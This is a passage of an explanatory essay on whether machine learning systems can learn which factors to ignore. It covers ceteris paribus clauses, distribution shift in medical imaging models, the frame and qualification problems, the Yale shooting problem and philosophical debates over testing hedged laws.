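# Can machines learn which factors to ignore without a human overseer? The ceteris paribus problem in machine learning

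## What does "other things being equal" mean, and why does it matter to a machine that learns?

The claim that aspirin cures headaches is true only when somebody with a headache and a suitable physiology swallows the tablet and nothing interferes. Pemberton and Cartwright (2014), in *Ceteris paribus laws need machines to generate them*, describe part of the process: salicylic acid crosses the stomach wall into the blood, travels to the brain and acts on the relevant cells there. People who recommend aspirin seldom mention such conditions, because they and their listeners take them for granted.

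Much of what people know about the world holds only when other things are equal, which is what the Latin phrase *ceteris paribus* means. A ceteris paribus clause is that condition, attached to a claim that can fail when unlisted factors interfere. Economics made the phrase famous. In his *Principles of Economics* (1890), Alfred Marshall wrote that the economist shuts inconvenient disturbing causes away for a time "in a pound called Caeteris Paribus" (a pound is an enclosure for stray animals); the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ceteris Paribus Laws* (2011) quotes the passage. Marshall thought these causes were still at work, but he ignored them so that he could study something else, and he thought sensible people had always done the same.

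Doing this well requires judging which factors can stay in the pound. Relevance judgement here means the ability to tell the factors that matter in a situation from those that can be ignored, even when the situation is unfamiliar. Adults do this all day without much effort. Can a machine learn to do it from data, or must a person always supply the judgement? The answer depends partly on what kind of condition "other things being equal" is.

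### Kinds of ceteris paribus clause

The phrase covers two easily confused conditions, which the philosopher Gerhard Schurz distinguished in 2002. Under a comparative clause, the other factors keep the same values. For example, "Other things being equal, a higher blood alcohol level makes a driver more likely to crash" compares two drivers, or one driver on two evenings, in the same road and weather conditions, however bad. Alcohol slows reactions, so a researcher who compared only drivers with equal reaction times would miss part of alcohol's effect. Schurz's definition therefore holds fixed only the factors that the changed factor does not itself influence.

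An exclusive clause requires interfering factors to be absent. For example, planets move in ellipses if no appreciable force except the sun's acts on them. Holding other forces constant isn't enough, because a steady pull from a large neighbour would still distort the ellipse. Cartwright once suggested "other things being right" as a better translation of "ceteris paribus" in such cases. Some claims need both conditions. A rise in demand raises the price of a good if supply stays the same (comparative) and no government has fixed the price (exclusive).

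Exclusive clauses also differ in whether anyone could write them out in full. With a definite clause, "all As are Bs" becomes "all As that meet condition C are Bs", where C names the disturbing factors to rule out and the new claim has no exceptions. With an indefinite clause, no such C is available. For example, birds can fly, except for penguins, ostriches, birds with broken wings, and other exceptions that no list could exhaust. It is not always obvious which kind a clause is. Hooke's law, that a spring stretches in proportion to the force on it, holds if nobody overstretches the spring, the material is elastic and homogeneous, and the temperature is uniform. The philosopher Wolfgang Spohn writes that physicists have cleared up most of the conditions, but then asks, "all of them?" The aspirin claim looks indefinite too, because so many things can go wrong in a human body.

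Philosophers dispute whether a claim with an indefinite clause has any testable content. Putting such claims into a computer raises a more practical problem. *Know your exceptions* (Sacco, Bozzato and Kutz, 2024) gives the example of a modeller who has to record that carnivora eat meat, although pandas, which belong to the order, mostly eat plants. If the modeller cannot list every exception, the entry amounts to "Carnivora eat meat except those that do not".

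### How a model learns, and what a test measures

In machine learning, a computer finds the rule from examples, so no one has to write it by hand. Suppose engineers want a program that detects pneumonia in chest X-rays. They collect images (the inputs) and a doctor's diagnosis for each image (the outcome, or label). They choose a family of candidate prediction rules, usually a neural network with millions of adjustable numbers, where each setting of the numbers is a different rule. They also choose a measure of error, such as the share of images on which the prediction differs from the diagnosis. During training, the computer searches for a setting with low error. It makes predictions with one setting, compares them with the labels, shifts the numbers in a direction that lowers the error, and repeats this many times. The setting at which the search stops is the trained model.

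A low error on the training examples proves little about how well a rule will work on new ones. Seldin (2025), in *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*, compares the candidate rules to archers who each take one trial shot for a place in a competition. If enough poor archers turn up, one will probably hit the bullseye by luck and get the place. Engineers guard against this by holding data back, which Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, calls the field's "one simple trick". *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) sets out the usual scheme, in which engineers use training data to set the model's adjustable numbers, use validation data to make other choices, such as when to stop the search, and leave test data untouched until the model is final.

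The test gives an average. For a model $f$ and $n$ test cases with inputs $x_i$ and labels $y_i$, it is

$$\hat{R}(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(f(x_i), y_i),$$

where $\ell$ is the error on a single case. What the engineers want to estimate is the expected error $R(f) = \mathbb{E}[\ell(f(X), Y)]$, the average over the whole population from which the test cases came. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, give three conditions that together justify the step from the first quantity to the second. The test data must be independent of the model. The test cases must be independent draws from one identical distribution, a distribution being the frequency with which each combination of input and outcome turns up. And there must be enough of them. A model that gets 17 cases out of 18 right scores 94.4%, but if only one of the 18 patients was ill, a model that called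 everybody healthy would have scored the same.

Freiesleben and Zezulka note that these conditions can sometimes be weaker. Engineers can do a good deal to meet the first and the third, but nobody can directly test the second, which is where the ceteris paribus clause applies.

### The clause that comes with a trained model

A hospital that buys the pneumonia detector needs to know how often it will be wrong about the hospital's own patients next year. Write $P$ for the distribution the test data came from and $Q$ for the distribution at the hospital. The test estimates the error under $P$, but the hospital needs the error under $Q$. The estimate carries over if $P$ and $Q$ are the same, or if they differ only in ways that leave the model's error unchanged. So a test result supports a claim of the form "this model will be wrong about three times in a hundred, other things being equal", though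 people almost never state the last four words. The "other things" are the background conditions, meaning everything about a situation, apart from the factors under study, that a claim or a trained model takes for granted. *Causal Inference Isn't Special* (2025) argues that moving from training to deployment always relies on an assumption that the learned relationships still hold. Ratti, in *Machine Learning and the Ethics of Induction*, connects this with a much older assumption about induction, that the world will not change drastically.

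This clause seems closest to the exclusive and indefinite kind described above. It requires the background conditions to stay within the range where the learned relation works, and nobody has a complete list of what could push them out of it. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, a 2026 review, names some differences between hospitals, such as how common a disease is, which patients other doctors refer, how staff record diagnoses, and which scanners and laboratory tests they use. It treats worse performance under such changes as expected. Other conditions, such as good lighting, are discovered only when something fails. *Beyond generalization* (Freiesleben and Grote, 2023) describes a model that graded eye disease as well as certified specialists did during development. In clinics in Thailand, it could not grade many of the photographs because staff had taken them in poor light.

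Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model learned from and the cases it is used on. Sometimes only the mix of inputs changes, while the relation between input and outcome stays the same. This is usually called covariate shift, a term that *Why Linear Models Can Still Work in a Complex and Changing World* (2026) defines. The probability of input $x$ occurring together with outcome $y$ is $p(x)\,p(y \mid x)$, where $p(x)$ is how often the input occurs and $p(y \mid x)$ is how likely the outcome is given that input. Under covariate shift, only $p(x)$ differs between the training environment and the one in use. An environment is a set of data gathered under one set of background conditions, such as one hospital or one year. A hospital with older patients might be an example of covariate shift, if a given X-ray means the same at every age. In worse cases the relation itself changes,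 so an input that used to indicate illness does so less strongly or not at all.

Large language models, which produce text by predicting one token (a small piece of text) at a time, also rely on other things being equal. *Words as Difference Makers* (2026) states that the user's query and the answer so far must determine the next token, or at least a fairly stable set of probabilities for it. This assumption can fail. For example, a question about who holds a public office reads the same before and after an election, though the right answer may have changed.

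Even a careful attempt to keep everything equal can miss something. ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs that researchers have long used to compare image classifiers. Freiesleben and Zezulka describe how, in 2019, Recht and colleagues collected a new set of images by the original procedure and tested well-known models on it. The models did about 11% to 14% worse. Recht's team attributed the drop to subtle shifts in how the images were collected, since the pattern of results was a poor fit for the explanation that researchers had tuned their models to the old test set.

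More data of the old kind cannot close the gap either. *Machine Learning Beyond Statistical Consistency for Hybrid AI* (2026) argues that no finite record implies that all data, past and future, come from one distribution, so a learner that relies on this has taken it as an axiom. This is logically correct, but its practical importance is easy to overstate. Data from the new hospital can reveal a shift once they arrive, though a person or a machine has to decide what to do before then.

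### Relevant for what?

Any two hospitals differ in many ways, and most of the differences do a model no harm. *A Resource-Efficient Hybrid Deep Learning Framework with External Validation*, a 2026 paper, describes a model that detects bleeding in brain scans. On scans from an emergency centre in Iraq, where the patients were mostly young and injured, the model reached an AUROC of 0.960. (AUROC is the chance that the model scores a randomly chosen scan with bleeding higher than a randomly chosen one without.) It also performed well on a second collection, in which most scans had slices 0.625 mm thick, compared with 3 to 5 mm in training. The changes in country, age and slice thickness hardly affected how well the model ranked scans.

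That conclusion applies only to ranking scans. *NeuroPlast*, another medical imaging paper from 2026, shows why the qualification is needed. A model trained on chest X-rays of children in Guangzhou was 97.9% accurate on patients from the same source and 79.5% accurate on images from Qatar and Bangladesh. It still caught 99.4% of the pneumonia cases in the new images, but it cleared only 59.4% of the healthy patients, so about two in five got a false alarm. A clinic that treats everyone the model flags could not accept that many false alarms. Yet the AUROC on the new images was 0.949, not far below the brain-scan model's figure, so a clinic that only wanted to know which X-rays a radiologist should read first could have ignored most of the effect of the change of source.

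The purpose also determines how large an effect must be to matter. Freiesleben and Grote observe that a model supporting clinical decisions needs to be far more stable than one filtering out emails from fraudulent academic publishers.

Relevance also depends on background conditions. The ancient Romans knew that malaria was more common near swamps, and they blamed the air. Pemberton and Cartwright point out that swamps matter only because the mosquitoes that carry the disease breed there. If people eliminate the mosquitoes, distance from the swamp stops mattering, even though the swamp remains. A factor is relevant if changing it would alter the outcome, given a purpose and a set of background conditions. Any other factor is irrelevant, or ignorable.

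### Three jobs for an overseer

At present, people do much of the filling in. An overseer here means a person outside the system who chooses what it learns from, decides where it may be used, or checks and corrects it during use. It helps to distinguish these jobs because they happen at different times and require different information.

Before training, somebody chooses the data, the inputs and the goal. Seldin notes that designing a good set of candidate rules normally draws on experience and knowledge of the subject. The choice of inputs can matter just as much. One pneumonia model that Freiesleben and Grote describe owed its good test results partly to hooks visible at the edges of the X-ray images, which were unrelated to the patients' lungs. An engineer makes a judgement about relevance for the model by cropping those edges before training, or by deciding that a missed pneumonia should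 count as a larger error than a false alarm.

Between training and use, somebody decides whether the model suits a new setting. In *Human Induction in Machine Learning*, Spelda and Stritecky describe deployment as a contract that rests on two inferences. The model infers from examples to new cases of the same sort, and the test measures how well it does so. Humans infer that the new setting is enough like the old one. If the human inference is wrong, even a high test score no longer supports the model's inference. On this account, a hospital that installs the pneumonia detector is predicting that its own setting is similar enough, even if nobody there thinks of it as a prediction.

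Once the model is in use, somebody checks its results and corrects it. These checks can catch what the earlier decisions missed, such as the lighting in the Thai clinics. But using the model can also cause changes that nobody could have found beforehand. Freiesleben and Grote give the example of a model that estimates which loan applicants will default. It treats social groups fairly at first. After a few months the more privileged applicants have learned to game it, and it charges marginalised groups higher interest rates. Deploying the model changed the background conditions, so even a perfect judgement about the setting on the first day would have gone out of date.

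All three jobs involve judging which factors are relevant, so a machine that could make this judgement might seem to need nobody to do them. This raises two separate questions. Can a machine learn from data to tell relevant factors from ignorable ones in new situations? If it can, does that make all three jobs unnecessary, or only some of them, or none?

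## Why can the irrelevant factors not be written down in advance?

The first people who tried to give a computer this judgement planned to write it in by hand rather than have the computer learn it. Around 1960 John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, proposed a program that would store facts as sentences of formal logic and decide what to do by deducing conclusions from them. Somebody who understood a task would write down what each action affects and what it leaves alone, so the program would never have to work out relevance for itself. People could manage to describe an action's effects, but not everything it leaves unchanged.

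### The frame problem

Suppose a computer has two rules about actions. Painting an object a certain colour gives it that colour, and moving an object to a place puts it there. Somebody paints a red chair blue in the house and then carries it to the garden. The rules imply that the chair is now in the garden, but not that it is still blue, because they leave open the possibility that carrying a chair changes its colour. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* uses a similar example to make this point.

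To get the obvious answer, somebody has to add that moving an object does not change its colour and that painting it does not change its position. Logicians call such statements frame axioms. In 1969 McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described and named the frame problem, which in its original sense is how to state in logic what an action leaves unchanged without writing out each of these axioms. They had been trying to prove that a person who looks up a telephone number and dials it will get into a conversation, and the proof failed until they added that somebody who has a telephone still has it after looking up a number.

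The number of statements grows quickly, because $M$ actions and $N$ facts that can change make $M \times N$ pairs, and most actions leave most facts alone. Ten actions and 100 facts make 1,000 pairs. If each action changes two facts, 20 pairs describe effects and the other 980 each need a frame axiom, which states that the action leaves the fact unchanged. Brachman and Levesque (2005), in *Actions*, put the total at about twice $M \times N$, since a fact can stay true or stay false and each case needs its own statement. They note that an object keeps its colour when somebody opens a door, uses the phone or elects a new Prime Minister of Canada, and a complete description would have to state each of these.

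Many of these axioms also have exceptions. Moving a chair does change its colour if it lands in a pot of paint. People seem to use a single rule of thumb, assuming that an action leaves a fact as it was unless there is some reason to think otherwise. Researchers call this the common sense law of inertia. Classical logic cannot express it because classical logic is monotonic, meaning that whatever follows from a set of premises still follows when more premises are added. To apply a rule with an open-ended set of exceptions, a program must be able to withdraw a conclusion when it learns something new, such as that the chair landed in paint.

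### The rowboat and the missing bridge

A similar difficulty, the qualification problem, arises before an action takes place, because no one can list every condition the action needs in order to succeed. McCarthy's 1980 paper *Circumscription* illustrates this with a rowboat. To cross a river in one, you need oars and rowlocks, which must be unbroken and fit each other. Anyone can keep adding requirements, and the rule for using a boat becomes almost impossible to apply long before the list is complete. Like the claim that birds can fly, the rule carries an indefinite ceteris paribus clause.

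McCarthy also describes giving somebody the puzzle about three missionaries and three cannibals who must cross a river in a boat that holds two. (If the cannibals ever outnumber the missionaries on either bank, they eat them.) The solver suggests walking half a mile upstream and using a bridge, which the puzzle neither mentions nor rules out. If you rule it out, he proposes a helicopter. If you give up and tell him the solution, he objects that the boat might leak or that a sea monster might swallow it. McCarthy thought it would be cheating to add to the puzzle that the boat is the only way across and that nothing can go wrong with it, because human solvers assume this without being told. He wanted a form of reasoning that would let a program assume it too.

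His proposal was circumscription, a rule for jumping to the conclusion that the things a program can show to have some property are the only things that have it. Write $T(P)$ for everything the program knows about a property $P$. Circumscribing $P$ adds the following statement for every candidate property $\Phi$:

$$\big[\,T(\Phi) \wedge \forall x\,(\Phi(x) \rightarrow P(x))\,\big] \rightarrow \forall x\,(P(x) \rightarrow \Phi(x))$$

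In words, if $\Phi$ would fit everything known about $P$, and everything with $\Phi$ also has $P$, then only things with $\Phi$ have $P$. Suppose a program is given only the facts that A, B and C are blocks. Let $\Phi$ be the property of being A, B or C. $\Phi$ fits these facts, and all three are blocks, so the program infers that there are no other blocks. If the program is then given the fact that D is a block, $\Phi$ no longer fits and the conclusion no longer follows. The rule is therefore nonmonotonic, unlike classical logic, as McCarthy intended.

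A person writes that the boat will get people across unless something prevents it, and circumscribes "prevents". If no obstacle follows from the facts at hand, the program concludes that there is none. This one sentence replaces an endless list of requirements, and adding a report of a leak cancels the conclusion. McCarthy thought that assigning low probabilities to bridges and sea monsters could not replace this method, because people settle on the normal reading of the puzzle before such possibilities occur to them, and so never give them a probability.

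He also acknowledged that the conclusion about the boat is correct only if the program has taken all the relevant facts into account. That is a fair assumption in a puzzle, where by convention the text mentions everything that matters, but at a real river it is a conjecture. A program that has no information about the hull will conclude that the hull is sound, and nothing in circumscription would prompt it to inspect the hull.

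### The Yale shooting problem

A few years later McCarthy applied the same device to the law of inertia. A fact normally survives an action, and where it does not, the case counts as an abnormality. The program assumes as few abnormalities as its sentences allow. This seemed to replace the 980 frame axioms with one. Then two researchers at Yale, Hanks and McDermott (1986), in *Default Reasoning, Nonmonotonic Logics, and the Frame Problem*, tried it on a very short story about a person and a gun. They gave the program four statements, which amount to these:

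1. At the start, the person is alive.
2. After somebody loads the gun, it is loaded.
3. If somebody shoots when the gun is loaded, the person is dead afterwards, and this counts as an abnormality.
4. Any fact that holds before an event still holds after it, unless there is an abnormality.

In the story, somebody loads the gun, waits for a while and shoots. Plainly the person should die.

We can reason forwards from the start, assuming at each step that nothing abnormal happens unless the statements require it. Once the gun is loaded, it stays loaded and the person stays alive through the wait. When the gun is fired, statement 3 requires an abnormality, because the person stops being alive, and this is the only abnormality in this version of events.

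We can also reason backwards from the end, starting with the assumption that the shot is not abnormal. The person then survives, so by statement 3 the gun cannot have been loaded when it was fired. But it was loaded just before the wait, so by statement 4 something abnormal must have happened during the wait. This version also contains one abnormality and satisfies all four statements.

| Moment | Expected version | Unwanted version |
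|---|---|---|
| Start | alive | alive |
| After loading | alive, gun loaded | alive, gun loaded |
| After waiting | alive, gun loaded | alive, gun not loaded |
| After shooting | dead | alive |
| The one abnormality | the shot ends "alive" | the wait ends "loaded" |

Every version has at least one abnormality, because if nothing were abnormal, the gun would stay loaded until the shot, and statement 3 would then make the shot abnormal. Circumscription ranks one version above another only if the first version's abnormalities are a proper subset of the second's. Here each version has one abnormality that the other lacks, so neither ranks higher, and counting abnormalities would not separate them either. The program can therefore conclude only what is true in both versions, which is that the person ends up either alive or dead.

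Hanks and McDermott showed that the other leading logics for default reasoning gave the same result. The rule "assume as little change as possible" is not enough to determine what to ignore, because it treats a gun that unloads itself and a bullet that kills as equally good explanations. People reject the self-unloading gun because they know that waiting does nothing to guns, but the program contained no statement of this.

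One early repair, by Yoav Shoham, preferred versions in which abnormalities happen as late as possible. The shot comes after the wait, so the program gets the right answer. Hanks and McDermott argued that this kind of repair got its answer entirely from the preference for late changes, which the logic did not justify. They also pointed out that if several years had passed before the shot, it would be reasonable to think the gun was no longer loaded. The preference gives strange answers in other stories too. If you park your car in the morning and find it gone in the evening, the preference implies that it was stolen just before you returned.

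### One axiom for each fact

A more lasting repair was to stop minimising change in general and to state what can cause each particular change. For every fact, somebody lists the actions that can make it true and those that can make it false, and then assumes that the lists are complete. In 1991 the logician Raymond Reiter showed how to pack all this into a single sentence per fact, which he called a successor-state axiom. Brachman and Levesque write one out for a small world in which robots drop and repair things and bombs go off:

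$$
\begin{aligned}
\mathit{Broken}(x, do(a,s)) \equiv\;& \exists r\,[a = \mathit{drop}(r,x) \wedge \mathit{Fragile}(x)] \\
\vee\;& \exists b\,[a = \mathit{explode}(b) \wedge \mathit{NextTo}(b,x,s)] \\
\vee\;& [\mathit{Broken}(x,s) \wedge \neg\exists r\,(a = \mathit{repair}(r,x))]
\end{aligned}
$$

Here $do(a,s)$ is the situation that results when action $a$ takes place in situation $s$. Under the axiom, an object is broken after an action in exactly three cases: a robot dropped it and it is fragile, a bomb exploded next to it, or it was already broken and the action was not a repair.

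Fewer axioms are needed because the letter $a$ stands for any action. The axiom does not mention painting, but painting is not a drop, an explosion or a repair, so the axiom implies that a vase that was whole before somebody painted it is whole afterwards. The world with ten actions and 100 facts now needs 100 of these axioms, plus ten that state when each action is possible and some that state that the actions differ from one another. The axioms also stay manageably short if only a few actions affect each fact.

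In the shooting story, the axiom for "loaded" would be that the gun is loaded after an action if and only if it was already loaded or the action was loading it. Waiting cannot unload the gun, because the axiom includes no action that unloads it. The person is alive after an action if and only if they were alive before and the action was not a shot from a loaded gun. So the shot kills the person, and there are no abnormalities for the program to compare.

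Default rules also regained researchers' confidence. In *The Dramatic True Story of the Frame Default*, the computer scientist Lifschitz traces the history of one that Reiter proposed in 1980. Under this rule, if Alice was in the room before Bob came in, a program concludes that she is still there unless it can derive that she isn't. The Yale example cast doubt on the rule, although Hanks and McDermott had tested a different default. In 1987 researchers noticed that defaults closely resemble rules in the programming language Prolog, which led to software that reasons with defaults reliably. Programmers in this tradition write effects as one-way rules. A program can infer from "the gun was loaded when somebody fired" that "the person is dead", but it cannot use the same rule in reverse to infer from the person's survival that the gun was unloaded. The unwanted version of the Yale story depended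 on that reverse inference.

Thielscher (1999), in *From Situation Calculus to Fluent Calculus*, argued that Reiter's axioms solve the problem of representing what stays the same but not the problem of inferring it. A program may still have to carry each of the 100 facts forward separately after every action, even if 98 did not change. Thielscher's own axioms update a description of the whole state instead. Still, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the logical problem "more-or-less solved", and that seems right.

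### How does a reasoner find what is relevant?

Philosophers took up the frame problem in the late 1970s and broadened it to the question of how a reasoner finds what is relevant without examining everything. For example, a robot that takes a teacup out of a cupboard must update its record of where the cup is. It can leave its records of the teapot's position and the room's temperature unchanged. But if there was a spoon in the cup, the spoon has moved too. A simple robot could check every record after each movement, but a robot that knew as much as a person would have far too many records to check.

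Most working programs of the time used what Drew McDermott called the "sleeping dog" strategy. They changed the records that an action directly concerned and left the rest alone. This is fast, but it gives the wrong result for the spoon.

Daniel Dennett's 1984 essay *Cognitive Wheels* illustrates the dilemma with three robots. The first, R1, learns that its spare battery is on a wagon in a room with a time bomb. It pulls the wagon out, but the bomb is on the wagon too, and R1 is blown up. R1 had a record of where the bomb was but had not inferred that the bomb would move with the wagon. Its designers then build R1D1, which works out the consequences of an action before it acts. R1D1 has just proved that pulling out the wagon will not change the colour of the walls, and is starting on a proof about the wheels, when the bomb goes off. The third robot, R2D1, sorts consequences into relevant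 and irrelevant ones. The bomb goes off while R2D1 sits motionless outside the room, because it has to establish that each of thousands of consequences is irrelevant before ignoring it.

R2D1 fails because it has to consider a consequence in order to dismiss it. A successor-state axiom would not have solved this. It would have given R2D1 a short proof that the walls keep their colour, but no way to decide whether that proof was worth starting while the bomb was ticking.

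Jerry Fodor argued that the difficulty is more than one of speed, because nothing fixes in advance which beliefs a robot may need to reconsider after it acts. He compared the task to testing a theory in science, where evidence can come from any field, and a fact about plants might one day count for or against a claim in astronomy. If any belief may bear on any other, a robot that consults only a fixed portion of its beliefs will sometimes leave out the one that matters, but it cannot consult them all. He called this "Hamlet's problem: when to stop thinking", and saw it as a fundamental barrier to explaining human belief as computation.

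Computers can search enormous stores of information quickly, but this doesn't explain how a reasoner would work out what to look up. A search engine can find every page that mentions both bananas and mandolins in a fraction of a second, but only after somebody has typed in those words. A better reply, which McDermott among others made, is that people don't solve the problem perfectly either. Chess beginners overlook consequences that they had all the information to foresee. A robot could likewise use rough rules to stop the search early and make some mistakes as a result. Fodor answered that this leaves open where the rules should stop the search, which was the original question.

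Fodor's answer is fair, but it shows less than he wanted. It is a strong argument against drawing a permanent boundary around the relevant facts, because eventually an important fact will lie outside it. But it does not rule out a reasoner who usually guesses well about where to look and is occasionally wrong, as people appear to be. Fodor also had in mind a machine that stores its beliefs as separate sentences and applies rules to them. Philosophers disagree about whether neural networks face the same difficulty. Some, following Hubert Dreyfus, think the difficulty comes from trying to capture relevance in rules at all.

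### What a person still has to supply

The logical solutions work on material that somebody has already selected, including the properties that the program's sentences can mention. Fodor gave an odd but effective example of why this choice matters. He defined every particle as a "fridgeon" whenever his fridge is switched on. Turning off the fridge then changes a property of every particle in the universe, so it is no longer true that most actions leave most things unchanged. Nobody would put fridgeons into a program, but logic does not exclude them. The law of inertia holds only for a sensible vocabulary, which people have so far provided.

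The person also lists the actions. Brachman and Levesque acknowledge that the version of the formalism they present allows no unnamed or hidden events. A friend might secretly unload the gun during the wait, but the program can allow for this only if somebody has listed unloading as a possible event. Otherwise, the program will prove that the target dies.

A successor-state axiom is correct only if its list of causes is complete, and nothing in the logic checks this. The axiom for "broken" omits frost, so it implies that a full water bottle left in a freezer stays whole. A default rule lets a program act without a complete list of exceptions and withdraw a conclusion later, but only if somebody has written a sentence that connects the new fact with the old conclusion. A program told that the boat has a leak cancels the crossing because somebody has already written that leaks prevent crossings.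 If the staff in the Thai clinics had entered "the room is dim" into a program of this kind, it would have concluded nothing from this unless somebody had already written a rule about lighting.

The CYC project, which Douglas Lenat started in 1984 to record common sense by hand, came closest to trying to write everything down. *The Frame Problem in Artificial Intelligence and Philosophy* describes its results as rather unimpressive given the huge resources used, and stresses that a machine also needs some mechanism for applying such knowledge to real problems. Each sentence the team added also gave the program one more thing to rule out whenever it had to decide what mattered.

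## Can a claim that holds only "other things being equal" be learned from evidence?

If a machine could learn from experience both a claim and the conditions under which it holds, nobody would need to write down the exceptions. But a machine can learn this way only if experience can count for or against the claim, and some philosophers think that is impossible when the claim has an open-ended ceteris paribus clause.

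*"Ceteris Paribus" Hedges* (Strevens, 2012) discusses the claim that printing money causes inflation. As stated, the claim is false, because people sometimes hoard the new notes and prices stay the same. If we add "other things being equal" without saying which things, the claim seems to mean that printing money causes inflation except when it doesn't. That is true whatever happens to prices, so it is no use to a government. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats this choice between a false claim and an empty one as the main challenge to such claims.

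### Can such a claim fail a test?

*Ceteris Paribus Lost* (Earman, Roberts and Smith, 2002) argues that adding "ceteris paribus" to a claim makes it untestable, because any counterexample might be a case in which other things were not equal. Suppose the company selling the pneumonia detector says it is accurate, other things being equal. A hospital finds that the detector is wrong about a third of its patients, and the company replies that conditions there must have been abnormal. If the company can always give this reply, nobody can refute its claim, and the next hospital learns nothing from it.

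Earman and colleagues do not object to clauses that people leave unfinished out of laziness. The philosopher Marc Lange argued that nobody could complete the law that a metal bar lengthens in proportion to the rise in its temperature, because one would have to add that nobody is hammering on one end, that no rigid casing surrounds the bar, and so on. Earman and colleagues answer that this list is endless only in everyday language. A physicist can say that no external stress acts on the bar's surface, which covers hammers, casings and everything else like them. Physicists can also work out what is safe to ignore. For example, an astronomer can use Newton's theory to calculate how weak the other forces on a planet must be for leaving them out to make no important difference to the predicted orbit.

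Biologists and economists seldom have a theory that does this for them. Earman and Roberts (1999), in *Ceteris Paribus, There Is No Problem of Provisos*, had already argued that nobody has an acceptable account of how to keep hedged claims from being trivial. According to the later paper, a scientist who writes "ceteris paribus" is only hinting at some more respectable claim.

Lange (2002) replies with an example from the eighteenth-century British navy. Only aristocrats were commissioned officers, unless a man was an aristocrat's protégé, or had committed fraud, or had shown exceptional gallantry as a sailor, "or something like that". The list is open-ended, but we can still imagine a counterexample, such as a navy that routinely commissioned shopkeepers' sons who had no patrons and had done nothing remarkable. So a claim can have content even if its list of exceptions is unfinished. According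 to Lange, that content comes from a tacit understanding of what would count as "like" the examples. Hüttemann (2014) similarly argues in *Ceteris Paribus Laws in Physics* that physics has methods for dealing with disturbing factors, so a law doesn't need to list them.

These replies seem right about people who already have the understanding or the methods. A machine would have to get them from somewhere.

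### What would make the claim true or false?

Woodward (2000), in *Explanation and Invariance in the Special Sciences*, asks whether a relation still holds when someone deliberately changes one of the things it relates. Changes in air pressure cause both storms and changes in a barometer's reading, so the readings and the storms are correlated. To test whether the readings cause the storms, an experimenter can set the dial high or low at random and nail it in place. Storms then occur regardless of the dial's position, which shows that the readings do not cause them.

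For Woodward, an intervention on $X$ with respect to $Y$ is, roughly, a change in $X$ that affects $Y$ only through $X$ and is not correlated with causes of $Y$ that lie off that path. A relation is invariant if it continues to hold under some range of interventions, even a narrow one. In New Hampshire between 1960 and 1972, a shift from below-average to above-average coverage in the *Manchester Union Leader* was associated with a 22 percent increase in the vote for the newspaper's candidate. Woodward thinks this relation can be causal, although it would probably break down if the very conservative paper began to endorse liberals. People who use such a relation need to recognise that they are inside its range, but they need not know exactly where it ends.

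This answers much of the untestability objection, because an experimenter can change the coverage and see whether the votes change. However, recognising an intervention requires causal knowledge. The experimenter with the nail must know, for instance, that air pressure does not influence the random number generator. Woodward acknowledges that his definition relies on causal notions but argues that it is not viciously circular, because those notions concern relations other than the one under test. A learner could therefore extend causal knowledge that it already has. If it started with none, it could not tell an intervention from any other change.

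Strevens gives the ceteris paribus clause itself a meaning. When biologists say that ravens are black, they intend to describe the results of whatever natural process colours ravens, which he calls the target mechanism. "Ceteris paribus, ravens are black" then means that ravens are black when the conditions the mechanism needs are in place and nothing interferes with it or undoes its effect. Biologists can make this claim without knowing what those conditions are.

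Suppose researchers who claim that ravens are black, other things being equal, find a population of grey ravens and conclude that the claim is false. Decades later they discover that an industrial pollutant had blocked the birds' pigment. Strevens thinks they would then say that the grey ravens had never counted against the claim, so it must have excluded the pollutant before anyone had heard of it. The claim is not empty either, because ravens could have turned out to be naturally grey. Economists once believed that higher inflation brought lower unemployment, but in the 1970s both rose together. Some mechanism produces the relation they described, but only while people's expectations about inflation stay constant. Their claim was false because it was about the mechanisms actually at work in Western economies.

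For this to work, the examples a scientist has in mind must share a mechanism. Henrietta Leavitt studied stars now called Cepheids, whose brightness rises and falls regularly, and found a relation between how bright they are and how long each cycle takes. She knew nothing about the cause, but it was the same in all of them. A doctor who studies "diabetes" without separating its two types is studying two mechanisms, and the Victorian diagnosis of "hysteria" did not correspond to any mechanism. Training examples can have the same defect, since a label like "pneumonia" may cover several conditions with little in common.

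Strevens thus explains how there can be something definite to learn before anyone knows what it is. But his account gives a learner little help in recognising when the conditions hold, and in his example competent biologists got this wrong for decades.

Pemberton and Cartwright want investigators to find the arrangement that produces the regularity. They call this arrangement a nomological machine, a set of parts stable enough to produce the same result repeatedly. In the Indian state of Tamil Nadu, a programme gave mothers money and taught them about nutrition, and malnutrition among their children fell markedly. The same programme failed in Bangladesh, where mothers-in-law controlled the family's money and men did the shopping, so teaching the mothers had little effect on what the children ate.

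Even a perfect randomised trial in Tamil Nadu would have shown only that the programme worked in families organised like the ones there. Pemberton and Cartwright conclude that using such results takes "messy contextual knowledge" of the kind a local anthropologist has. That may be too pessimistic about data. If the records had covered both places and included who bought the food, a learner could have found the difference without an anthropologist, and statistical methods that compare environments try to do this. With records from Tamil Nadu alone, though, the same family member might have bought the food in nearly every household, so the data would not have shown that this mattered.

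### Two accounts of how a learner could proceed

Glymour (2002), in *A Semantics and Methodology for Ceteris Paribus Hypotheses*, describes a proposal by Wolfgang Spohn before making his own. Spohn's learner ranks propositions, and the ranking represents how firmly it will keep trusting a claim's predictions after counterexamples. A learner that expects birds to fly may hold that claim less firmly after seeing a penguin, but does not drop it. Testing the claim means adjusting this firmness, by a suitable procedure, as examples and counterexamples accumulate.

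Such a learner needs a starting claim, an initial ranking and a rule for changing it. According to Glymour, only a few of the many proposed rules, including one of Spohn's, lead reliably to the truth. Spohn defines normal conditions as all the conditions in which the claim holds, which Glymour calls elegant but perhaps unsatisfying. The definition is accurate, but a hospital cannot use it to check whether its own conditions are normal without first finding out whether the claim holds there.

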